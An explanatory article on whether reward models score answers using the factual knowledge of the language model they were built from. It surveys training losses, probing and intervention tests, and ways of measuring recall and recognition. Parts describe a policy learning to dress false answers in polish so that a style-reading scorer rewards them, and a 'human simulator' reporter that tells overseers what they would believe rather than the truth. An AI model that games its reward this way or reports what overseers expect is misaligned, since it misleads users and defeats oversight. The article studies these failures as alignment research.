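# Do reward models judge answers with the knowledge the underlying language model has?

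## How a reward model is made from a language model

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a number meant to represent how good the answer is. Developers make it by retraining an existing language model on comparisons between answers, then use it to score the answers of another language model, the policy model. The two often start from the same pretrained network, the base model, and so begin with the same knowledge. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a true answer scored high because the reward model used that knowledge or because the answer had features that tend to accompany good answers, such as length or a confident tone.

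*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common uses of the scores. One is to pick the best of several sampled answers. The other is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. A polished falsehood that scores well therefore reaches the reader in the first case, and in the second it trains the policy to write more like it.

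### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 48 in the largest GPT-2). A token's vector after any given layer is called a hidden state.

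Each layer changes the hidden states in two ways. Its attention heads move information between tokens: a head computes how much weight the current token should give to each earlier one, and copies in material from those with large weights. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each token separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the outcome as a sum:

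new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole text. In an ordinary language model, a final output layer converts that hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2).

### Two models from one base

Developers pretrain a base model to predict the next token over a very large body of text. To turn it into a policy, they fine-tune it on examples of good answers and often train it further with reinforcement learning. The policy keeps the base model's vocabulary output, which it uses to generate text.

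To get a reward model, they remove the vocabulary output and attach a reward head, a linear layer with a single output. They feed in the prompt and the answer as one text, take the final-layer hidden state h at the last token, and compute

r = w·h + b

where w is a vector of learned weights and b a constant. The head is tiny. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of two open models that Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined, h has 4,096 entries, so w has 4,096 weights, on top of a body with about 8 billion. (Because h is a sum over layers, r also splits into one contribution per component.) Standard practice discards the outputs at all other tokens, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Whatever the network computes in the middle of an answer counts only if attention carries it to the end.

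Training normally updates the body as well as the head, so h changes too. The training is also brief. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes training a reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with one pass through the human preference data. Training for longer gave worse results.

Reward models vary in how much they share with their policies. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), the reward model starts as a copy of the policy's fine-tuned network with a new head. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) includes experiments in which ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, supplied preferences for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Those two models share no weights, and they learned any facts they have in common separately.

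### The Bradley–Terry loss

The training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label that marks one as better. The labels come from human annotators or from a prompted language model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and answer i beats answer j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Setting p = e^r and dividing through gives

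P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_c − r_r), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

Training lowers the average of L over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

Huo and colleagues give an example in which the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scores two answers to a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. Answer A, in one sentence, calls them the powerhouses of the cell and mentions cellular respiration. Answer B is longer and more technical, and wrongly says they make proteins from messenger RNA. The model gave A a score of 1.23 and B a score of −0.92, and humans also preferred A. The gap is 1.23 − (−0.92) = 2.15. The model's probability that A is preferred is therefore σ(2.15) ≈ 0.896, and the loss is −ln 0.896 ≈ 0.110.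 If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 2.26.

The size of each weight update also depends on the gap between the two scores. The gradient of the loss includes the factor 1 − σ(r_c − r_r), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly and with confidence hardly change the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as implicit mining of hard examples.

| Score gap (chosen − rejected) | Probability that chosen wins | Loss | Gradient factor |
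|---|---|---|---|
| −2.15 | 0.104 | 2.260 | 0.896 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2.15 | 0.896 | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both would leave every figure in the table unchanged. A score of 1.23 therefore means nothing by itself. Because b is added to both scores, it cancels too, and the gap reduces to w·(h_c − h_r), which measures how far apart the two final hidden states lie along the direction w.

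### What the loss leaves open

Any difference between two answers can lower the loss if it moves h along w in the direction of the label. In the mitochondria pair, A is both more accurate and more concise, and Huo and colleagues note that we can't tell from the scores which of these qualities the model picked up. If one reward model detected the error in B and another only gave long answers lower scores, but both scored A at 1.23 and B at −0.92, they would have the same loss of 0.110 and the same small gradient factor.

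The fading gradient can make this worse, depending on the data. If the true answer in most training pairs is also the better written one, a model that responds to style soon ranks those pairs confidently, and they then do little to teach it to use the facts. If the better written answer is false and the annotators caught the error, the same model ranks the pair wrongly. The pair's gradient factor then stays above one half, so it keeps pushing the weights towards whatever does predict the label. The outcome therefore depends largely on how many such pairs the dataset contains.

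Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and they may reward confidence in a wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. When they do, the loss penalises a reward model for scoring the correct answer higher. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the label records which answer won but not which qualities decided it, and argues that Bradley–Terry models therefore tend to pick up surface correlations. The paper uses this argument to motivate a different training method, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test on a given model. The loss function does not inherently favour style over truth, so if a base model's factual knowledge predicts the labels better than style does, training can lower the loss by using that knowledge.

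### Scalar, process and generative reward models, and LLM judges

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which is what "reward model" usually means. Instead of general preferences, some scalar reward models learn from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and outcome reward models learn from single answers marked right or wrong. These labels depend on whether the final answer is correct, but Lambert observes that they miss errors in the reasoning that led to it.

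A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes two kinds of step label. A label may record whether the step is correct, or it may estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from there. A correct step can still be unlikely to lead to the right answer, so a low score of the second kind does not show that the step is wrong.

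Generative reward models keep the language model's vocabulary output. They write an assessment first, and the score comes from that text or from the probability of a word such as "Yes". A few designs add a reward head that scores the answer after the critique. Writing first lets a generative model state the relevant fact and then compare the answer with it, whereas a scalar model has to make any such comparison within a single pass through its layers.

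An LLM judge is an off-the-shelf language model with grading instructions in its prompt and no training for the task. Lambert reproduces one well-known judging prompt, which tells the model to consider accuracy and to disregard length. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* credits such judges with broad world knowledge but describes them as prone to stylistic shortcuts all the same. Liu and colleagues file judges under generative reward models, and Lambert treats the two terms as near synonyms. For the question of what reward training does to a model's knowledge they need separating, because preference training has not altered the judge for this purpose. (The survey also lists implicit reward models, which take the score from how far fine-tuning has shifted a policy's probabilities.)

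The sources disagree about which kind works best. Liu and colleagues report that generative models typically beat scalar models built on the same base in the direct comparisons available for some reasoning tasks, and that scalar models in particular often fail to generalise to new domains and formats. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model evaluations. Differences between the tests may account for much of the disagreement. Accuracy figures do not show what a model based its score on, and a finding about this for one kind of model needs a fresh test before it can be applied to another. If a generative model correctly explains why answer B is wrong about mitochondria, the explanation shows that the fact is available to that model, but a scalar model from the same base may still have scored B on its length.

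### How a language model retrieves a fact

Most research on factual retrieval uses prompts that stop just before the fact, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next token should be "Apple". Geva and colleagues found three steps in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The early layers add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state at its last token ("Music"). The relation ("is owned by") then passes to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that fits. The evidence comes from disabling parts of the models. In GPT-2, cancelling the early MLPs cut the share of subject-related words readable from the subject's hidden state by about 88%, while cancelling attention there cut it by less than 30%. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted word by up to 60%.

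The extraction step is less selective than this outline suggests. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied mainly Pythia-2.8B and found that it adds up several partial signals. When a prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, some attention heads raise the scores of attributes of the Colosseum, such as Rome and Italy, and others raise the scores of countries in general, such as Spain and Italy. Italy scores highest because both groups raise it. Some of the heads that raise a subject's attributes do so whatever the question is. For example, one still raised "basketball" on a prompt about Michael Jordan's country.

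Facts are also spread across a model's layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that still produced the right answer, using 2,000 prompts for each model. The sets usually contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and for about 80% of the facts a second, deeper set also worked. Whether the models use these second sets in normal operation is unknown.

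The details of fact retrieval also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention contributed more in Qwen-based models. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) changed the part of the hidden state that specifies which fact to fetch. In Qwen2.5-3B, this altered the answer at earlier layers and had less effect at later layers, once the content had formed. Gemma and Llama did not show the same pattern. Findings about retrieval in one family are therefore a poor guide to a reward model built on another.

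Larger models can chain such steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model represented Texas internally as an intermediate step to answering "Austin". When they replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

In all of these experiments, a language model supplies a missing word. A reward model receives a text that already contains the word, right or wrong. At the start of reward training, it still has the base model's layers, so its hidden state at "Beats Music" holds the same attributes as the base model's. To affect the score, those attributes have to be compared with the owner named in the answer, and the result has to be carried, perhaps across hundreds of tokens, to the last position in a form that w detects.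 Preference training can strengthen this process, but the loss can also fall without it wherever other cues predict the labels.

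## What would count as using the same knowledge

In the mitochondria pair, RM-Mistral-7B gave the lower score to the answer with the false claim about making proteins. Suppose the base model knew that ribosomes do that job. The statement that the reward model "used the same knowledge" could then mean three things, in rising order of strength:

1. Presence: the reward model's hidden states still carry the fact.
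2. Dependence: the score depends on the fact, so the answer lost points because it was false.
3. Shared parts: the score depends on the fact through the same attention heads and MLPs that the policy uses to recall it.

A score cannot depend on a fact the network does not encode, so each claim implies the ones above it but not the ones below it.

### Presence

Researchers usually test whether a model has a piece of knowledge with a probe, a small classifier trained to tell true answers from false ones using only the model's hidden states. The probe should work on facts outside its training set, and it should beat any classifier that uses only surface features of the text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe that predicted whether a model would correctly answer a question beat the best predictor built from features of the question by only about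 3 percentage points. It did slightly worse on obscure items.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes between public and private information in a model's hidden state. Public information, such as the domain of the question, is available to any model that processes the text. Private information is specific to one model, such as whether its own memory retrieval succeeded. This distinction suggests a control for reward models, which is to train the same probe on a second model that lacks the fact. If that probe does equally well, the original result is not evidence that the reward model knows the fact.

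A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the fact may sit at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear classifier misses. The exception is the last token's final hidden state, because the reward head is a linear readout of that state. If no linear probe there can rank the true answers in a set of pairs above the false ones, the score can't either. The fact may still be present elsewhere in the network, but the score doesn't use it on those pairs.

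### Why presence does not establish dependence

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, an early transformer, uses the information that probes can find in it. They trained probes to read a linguistic property from the hidden states, removed the directions those probes relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. A probe could identify whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. Removing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with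 how much removing the property hurt word prediction. BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as the paper notes, so the phrase-boundary result holds only for the layer they tested.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to judging in *The Validation Gap*. They gave four small language models arithmetic solutions to check, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four could work out the correct sum every time. But when the same wrong number appeared in both the equation and the final answer, they had great difficulty telling the solution from a correct one, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B succeeded on only about 12% of pairs. The models relied on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the two numbers, while the correct sum became readable only in higher layers, too late for the check. When the researchers added the hidden state from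 layer 22 back in at layer 1, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's error detection improved by about 81%. Reward models could have the same problem, although this study tested language models prompted to judge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found that probes can recover correct answers from models trained to give wrong ones, but such probes show only that a model has the knowledge, not that it uses it.

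To show that the score depends on the base model's knowledge, an experimenter has to change something and observe a change in the score. The simplest change is to make a true answer false while keeping its style the same. The average drop in score is the truth effect. If the score depends on the base model's knowledge, the truth effect should be clearly positive for facts the base model knows and close to zero for facts it doesn't. A truth effect near zero on known facts would be strong evidence against dependence. An equally large effect on known and unknown facts would suggest that the edits had changed something besides truth.

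The other option is to change the hidden states. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) gives four steps for showing that a model uses a piece of information: the model contains it, performs worse without it, loses more performance than when random information is removed, and recovers when it is put back. Removing the information tests whether the model needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that activation patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. In a reward model, one could copy part of the hidden state from a run on the true answer into a run on the false one and see whether the score rises. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a further requirement from earlier work, that the experimenter should change one factor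 and predict the direction of the effect beforehand.

### Why dependence does not establish shared parts

A reward model can respond to a fact without retrieving it the way the policy does. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), language models used largely different components to answer from a supplied passage than to answer from memory. A reward model whose prompt includes the source passage might therefore score false answers lower without retrieving the facts from memory.

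Recall and recognition also differ when no passage is available. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned models from four open families on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and for a time verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. After the researchers retrained them on a changed version of each fact, the models gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the old and the new when asked to verify. If scoring resembles verification, a policy could give the updated answer while a reward model with the same training scored the outdated one just as highly. These results do not prove that recall and recognition use different parts of the model, since a weak signal in shared parts might be enough for a yes or no but not to produce a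 name.

Evidence for shared parts has to come from inside both models. An experimenter would find the components that the policy needs to recall a fact and disable their counterparts in the reward model. If the models share these parts, the truth effect should disappear and the style effect should largely remain. Disabling equally many random components should do less damage to the truth effect. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on LLM judges in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They disabled the judging components and measured the harm to the models' knowledge.

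If the truth effect survived, that would be only limited evidence against the claim, because the reward model might be using a backup route. Hochman and colleagues found that a second set of layers often suffices. Different attribution methods can also select different components for the same model and task, so Feldhus and colleagues retrace their circuits with a second method. The claim is well defined only when the reward model and policy share a base model. ArmoRM and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct do not, so one can ask only whether some parts of each do similar jobs.

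### Why benchmark accuracy cannot decide

Imagine a test set of 1,000 pairs, each with one true and one false answer. In 900 pairs the true answer is also the more polished one, and in the other 100 the false answer is. Two very different scorers get the same result:

| Scorer | Correct where truth and polish agree (900) | Correct where they conflict (100) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only polish | 900 | 0 | 90% |
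| Ignores polish and judges 90% of the facts correctly | 810 | 90 | 90% |

More generally, let p be the share of pairs in which truth and polish agree, A the overall accuracy, and c the accuracy on the conflicting pairs. Accuracy on the agreeing pairs is at most 1, so A ≤ p + (1 − p)c, and therefore

c ≥ (A − p) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.9, a scorer can reach 90% overall accuracy while getting every conflicting pair wrong. An overall accuracy of 95% guarantees only that it gets at least half of those pairs right, and guaranteeing 90% on them requires an overall accuracy of 99%. p can also change after the test, because a policy trained against the polish-only scorer learns to polish everything it writes, including its false answers. If conflicting pairs came to make up half of the total, that scorer's accuracy would fall to 50%.

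Some benchmarks isolate pairs in which style and quality conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses the hard setting of RM-Bench, in which the better answer is always plainer than the worse one, and builds a second set from pairs in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. A high score on such a set rules out a scorer that simply rewards style. But a scorer that always chose the plainer answer would get every conflicting pair right and every other pair wrong, so the test needs both kinds of pairs. Even a scorer that does well on both might rely on another cue that correlates with truth in that dataset.

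In trained reward models too, accuracy does not show what a score depends on. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on preference data after swapping a share of the labels. As that share rose, pairwise accuracy and the average gap between scores diverged. When half the labels were swapped, they contained no information about which answer was better, yet the scores were still not random. They correlated more strongly with answer length, at 0.39 compared with 0.16 for clean labels. Benchmark accuracy alone therefore cannot establish that a reward model's scores depend on the language model's knowledge, let alone that the two models use the same internal parts.

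### Direct translators and human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described an earlier form of this problem, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor uses camera footage and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the picture still looks fine. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the swap. Developers therefore attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

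The training labels come from people who watch the video, and two kinds of reporter fit them. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of the diamond into an answer. A human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened, but differ when the video is misleading. Christiano and colleagues point out that both reporters have the same training loss even if the labels are flawless, so training could produce either one. Any systematic mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, because it can reproduce the mistake.

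A reward head shares the base model's computation in much the same way, and its labels record what raters preferred. Suppose raters choose a polished but false answer over a true one in 6% of training pairs. One scorer always ranks the true answer higher and another always predicts the raters' choice, both with a score gap of 2.15. The second scorer has a loss of 0.110 on every pair. The truthful scorer has that loss on 94% of pairs and 2.260 on the rest, averaging about 0.239. Gradient descent on these labels therefore moves the model away from the truthful scorer. Random rater errors would not have this effect, because nothing in the text predicts them and a scorer could match them only by memorising the pairs.

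Raters may reasonably prefer an answer for its clarity, so predicting their choice is part of a reward model's job. A human simulator may also use a great deal of factual knowledge, because predicting the choices of a well-informed rater requires knowing what that rater knows. It would score true answers higher on familiar facts, but not where raters share a misconception. The most informative test items are therefore facts that the base model knows and raters tend to get wrong. Real reward models can also predict raters poorly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations on answers with controlled biases, and linked this to artifacts in the training data that the models had magnified.

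### When using knowledge is the easier solution

There are also good reasons to expect training to produce a direct translator instead. Christiano and colleagues argue that a direct translator may be simpler, because it needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, whereas a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. It may also use less computation, since it reuses inferences the predictor has already made. But they also construct cases where the direct translator has neither advantage. A base model trained on human writing also has to model what people believe, so a simulator could reuse existing computation too.

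Experiments give the optimistic view partial support. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones, reasoning that flawed labels might be enough to draw out what the strong model already knows. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Recovery was particularly poor for reward modelling. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that a student model corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors, which may help to explain such differences. Mistakes that come from favouring polished answers are probably easy to fit, because a model can detect polish without knowing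 any of the facts.

How available the knowledge is at the start of training also matters. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), researchers fine-tuned small transformers on counting tasks with a spurious cue in the data. Models that had seen the relevant token often enough in pretraining avoided the cue. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a bias towards features that are easier to extract. That work concerns policies, but if reward training has a similar bias, a reward model might use a well-known fact that is already explicit in the hidden state, and rely on the answer's polish where the fact is obscure.

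In the table below, "yes" means that a clear result, with suitable controls, can bear directly on the claim.

| Test | Presence | Dependence | Shared parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring what the base model knows | In the base model only | No | No |
| Editing facts and style separately | Yes, if the score responds | Yes | No |
| Altering the question or the reasoning | Yes, if the score responds | Yes | No |
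| Probing hidden states for correctness | Yes | No | No |
| Attributing the score to layers, components and features | No | Suggests where to intervene | Suggests where to intervene |
| Disabling or patching the parts that recall uses | Yes, if the score responds | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing the reward model with its base model | Yes | No | Only whether the parts have changed |
| Comparing the mistakes of judge and policy | No | Indirect evidence | Indirect evidence |

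## Measuring what the underlying model knows

The truth effect is informative only for facts the base model knows, because a reward model can't ignore knowledge it never had. Experimenters should therefore identify which test facts the base model knows before editing any answers.

| Group | Base model produces the answer | Base model tells it from false answers | What a truth effect near zero suggests |
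|---|---|---|---|
| Recallable | Yes | Yes | The score ignores knowledge that the base model can readily use |
| Recognisable only | No | Yes | The score ignores knowledge that the base model can use for judging |
| Unknown | No | No | Nothing, because there was no knowledge to ignore |

A few facts will fit none of these groups because the model produces the right answer but also accepts a wrong one. The small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested on arithmetic did this. Such facts need a separate group, because a reward model that misses the error may just share the base model's weakness at checking answers.

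A scalar reward model has no vocabulary output, so it can't answer questions in words. Tests of what the underlying model knows have to run on the exact checkpoint the reward model was initialised from, because fine-tuning can change what a model recalls. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 65% to 44%, but its multiple-choice accuracy on a matched subset of those facts barely changed. An experimenter who tested only the fine-tuned model's recall would have classified many facts as unknown that the model could still recognise.

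### Testing recall

A single question is a poor test of recall, because the answer can change with the prompt and with random sampling. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S base model with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they took the greedy answer, which always uses the most probable next token, and 16 random samples. Their method, SliCK, sorts facts into four grades:

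- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer is right for all ten prompts.
- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer is right for some of them.
- WeaklyKnown: only random samples are ever right.
- Unknown: no answer is right.

On questions built from the Wikidata database, the shares for the four grades were 24%, 23%, 17% and 36%. Keeping the grades separate is useful because further training affects them differently. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy by about 13 percentage points on HighlyKnown facts and by considerably more on MaybeKnown facts.

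"Unknown" in SliCK means only that the model never produced the correct answer when sampled, so the label depends on the number of samples. If a model gives the correct answer 1% of the time, the chance that it never appears is about 20% with 160 independent samples (0.99^160) and 92% with eight.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test that also varies the question. A fact counts as known only if the model can answer two phrasings of the question in each direction. For example, Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, so the model must name the club when given the band and the band when given the club. The model is sampled eight times per question, and more than half of the gradable answers must be right.

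Grading is another source of error. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that their model answered correctly before fine-tuning but that exact string matching marked wrong afterwards. About 77% of the failures came from wordiness or formatting, and adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the answers. Recall tests therefore need worked examples and a grader that accepts paraphrases. They also need to count refusals separately, because a model may decline a question it could have answered.

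The test should also match the kind of reward model. A scalar reward model has to score an answer in one pass, so it should be compared with what the base model can recall without written reasoning. For a generative reward model, the base model should be allowed to reason first. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-optimised models had stored but could not recall directly, so this choice affects how much the base model appears to know.

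### Testing recognition

To test recognition, the experimenter shows the model a question with a candidate answer and asks whether the answer is correct. Each fact needs a correct candidate and at least one incorrect one, and the test as a whole needs equal numbers of each. Otherwise a model can score well by always giving the more common verdict.

The false candidates have to be plausible. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Calderon and colleagues give each question three distractors that match the correct answer in type and theme. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead draws false candidates from the model's own wrong answers, which are often the hardest for it to reject. This method suits reward models particularly well, since a policy from the same base model is likely to make similar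 errors.

A strict test counts a fact as recognisable only if the model ranks the true answer above every false one. With three false answers, a random scorer still passes a quarter of the time, so some facts the model doesn't know will be counted as recognisable by luck. Repeating the test with other prompts and false answers reduces their number, and running it on facts the model cannot have seen gives an estimate of how many remain.

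Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LUMOS* using OLMo 2, a model family with a public training corpus. For unseen facts, they chose events after the models' release cut-off and removed any question that at least one of the three model sizes had answered correctly in open form. The models still picked the right option for 33–44% of the remaining multiple-choice questions, which is evidence of good guessing rather than stored knowledge.

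### Correcting for a lean towards yes or no

Survey researchers use the term acquiescence bias for a tendency to agree with any statement, as *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some language models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". It measures accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", then reports the lower figure, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

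Ye and colleagues had OLMo 2 7B judge whether its own answers were right. Its judgements were correct 28% and 34% of the time on two sets of questions from its training data, and 61% and 66% of the time on two sets about later events. A strong lean towards "incorrect", rather than better judgement on unfamiliar material, explains nearly all of this difference. The model had answered about 76% and 70% of the trained questions correctly, but only 34% and 33% of the later ones, so calling every answer wrong would have scored 24%, 30%, 66% and 67%.

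Signal detection theory separates such a lean from the ability to tell true from false. Let H be the share of true candidates the model accepts and FA the share of false ones it accepts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model separates true candidates from false ones. The criterion c measures its bias towards "yes" or "no", with negative values indicating a bias towards "yes". Suppose one model accepts 95% of true candidates and 75% of false ones, and another accepts 62% and 25%. Their sensitivities are almost identical, at 0.97 and 0.98, but their criteria are −1.16 and 0.18. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of true candidates accepted and false ones rejected, is 60% for the first model and 68.5% for the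 second. When true and false candidates are balanced, a model gains nothing by always giving the same verdict, but a bias towards one verdict can still make it look less knowledgeable than it is.

Estimates of a model's lean toward yes or no don't transfer well from one test to another. *Represented but misread* (2026) changed prompts in ways meant to shift only the criterion, which measures this lean. In the 14 comparisons where answers were not already near all-yes or all-no, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14, while sensitivity did so in only three. The criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 open models and found that a correction based on output probabilities depended heavily on the model, dataset and prompt format.

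Ranking candidate answers to the same question is usually the better way to measure what the underlying model knows when comparing it with a reward model. A constant bias shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. Also, only the differences between reward scores are meaningful.

### How recall and recognition separate during training

It is hard to study how a model's knowledge develops using real facts, because nobody knows how often each one appeared in the training data. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that a substance named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, one with 3–4 billion parameters and one with 11–14 billion.

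The training data contained only ten paraphrased statements of each fact. It included none of the question formats, so practice at giving verdicts could not explain a correct one. The researchers asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to control for a bias toward answering yes or no. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cured real diseases such as malaria, to check that the models had learned the specific fact and not just a preference for the new word.

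Early in training, recognition was ahead of recall in every model family and at both sizes. The gap usually closed with more training, but in Phi-4 Mini it lasted throughout. It could not be detected from the training loss, which could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed. Recall and recognition therefore need to be tested separately, even when the loss on a fact is low.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off well above recall. Larger models and models that had trained longer on the invented facts retained more. Reward training is also further training on other material, so these results are relevant to choosing test facts for a reward model. After reward training, the model may still recognise a fact that the base model could barely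 recall.

For the updating experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every paraphrase and continued training. The model then produced only the new answer but accepted both, which they call a "multi-verse" state. They attribute this to the training data, which included the new fact but no statement that the old one was false. Similarly, news reports usually name a new office-holder without denying that the predecessor still holds the post.

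Outdated answers therefore make useful distractors, but they need their own category. If a reward model scores the old and new answers alike, its scores may accurately reflect a base model that treats both as correct. The same reward model might still give a lower score to an answer that was never true.

These experiments are limited evidence about reward models. The models wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, which a scalar reward model cannot do. They also learned the facts from short, clean sentences after pretraining, whereas most of a base model's knowledge comes from pretraining on messier text.

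### Measuring the gap, and checks on frontier models

Davidson and colleagues define the value of a model as a source of facts in two ways. Generative utility, U_G, is the average probability that it produces the correct answer. Verification utility is

U_V = (1 − α) · P(accepts a true answer) + α · P(rejects a false answer)

where α is the probability that the user proposes a false answer. Because a constant verdict can already earn max(α, 1 − α), they subtract that amount:

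U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

They apply this to basketball scores from around 2013. GPT 5.4, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. When half the answers are false (α = 0.5), U_V is 0.84 and U_V′ is 0.34, so its verdicts are clearly useful. When only a tenth are false (α = 0.1), U_V is 0.808 and U_V′ is −0.092, so using the same verdicts is worse than accepting every answer.

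In a second version, the model checks candidate answers it generated itself. The error rate is then α_m = 1 − U_G, and the gain from self-checking is Δ = U_SV − U_G, where U_SV is verification utility on the model's own answers. This is closer to a reward model grading a policy from the same base. A test on prepared false answers cannot show whether such a judge tends to accept the policy's errors.

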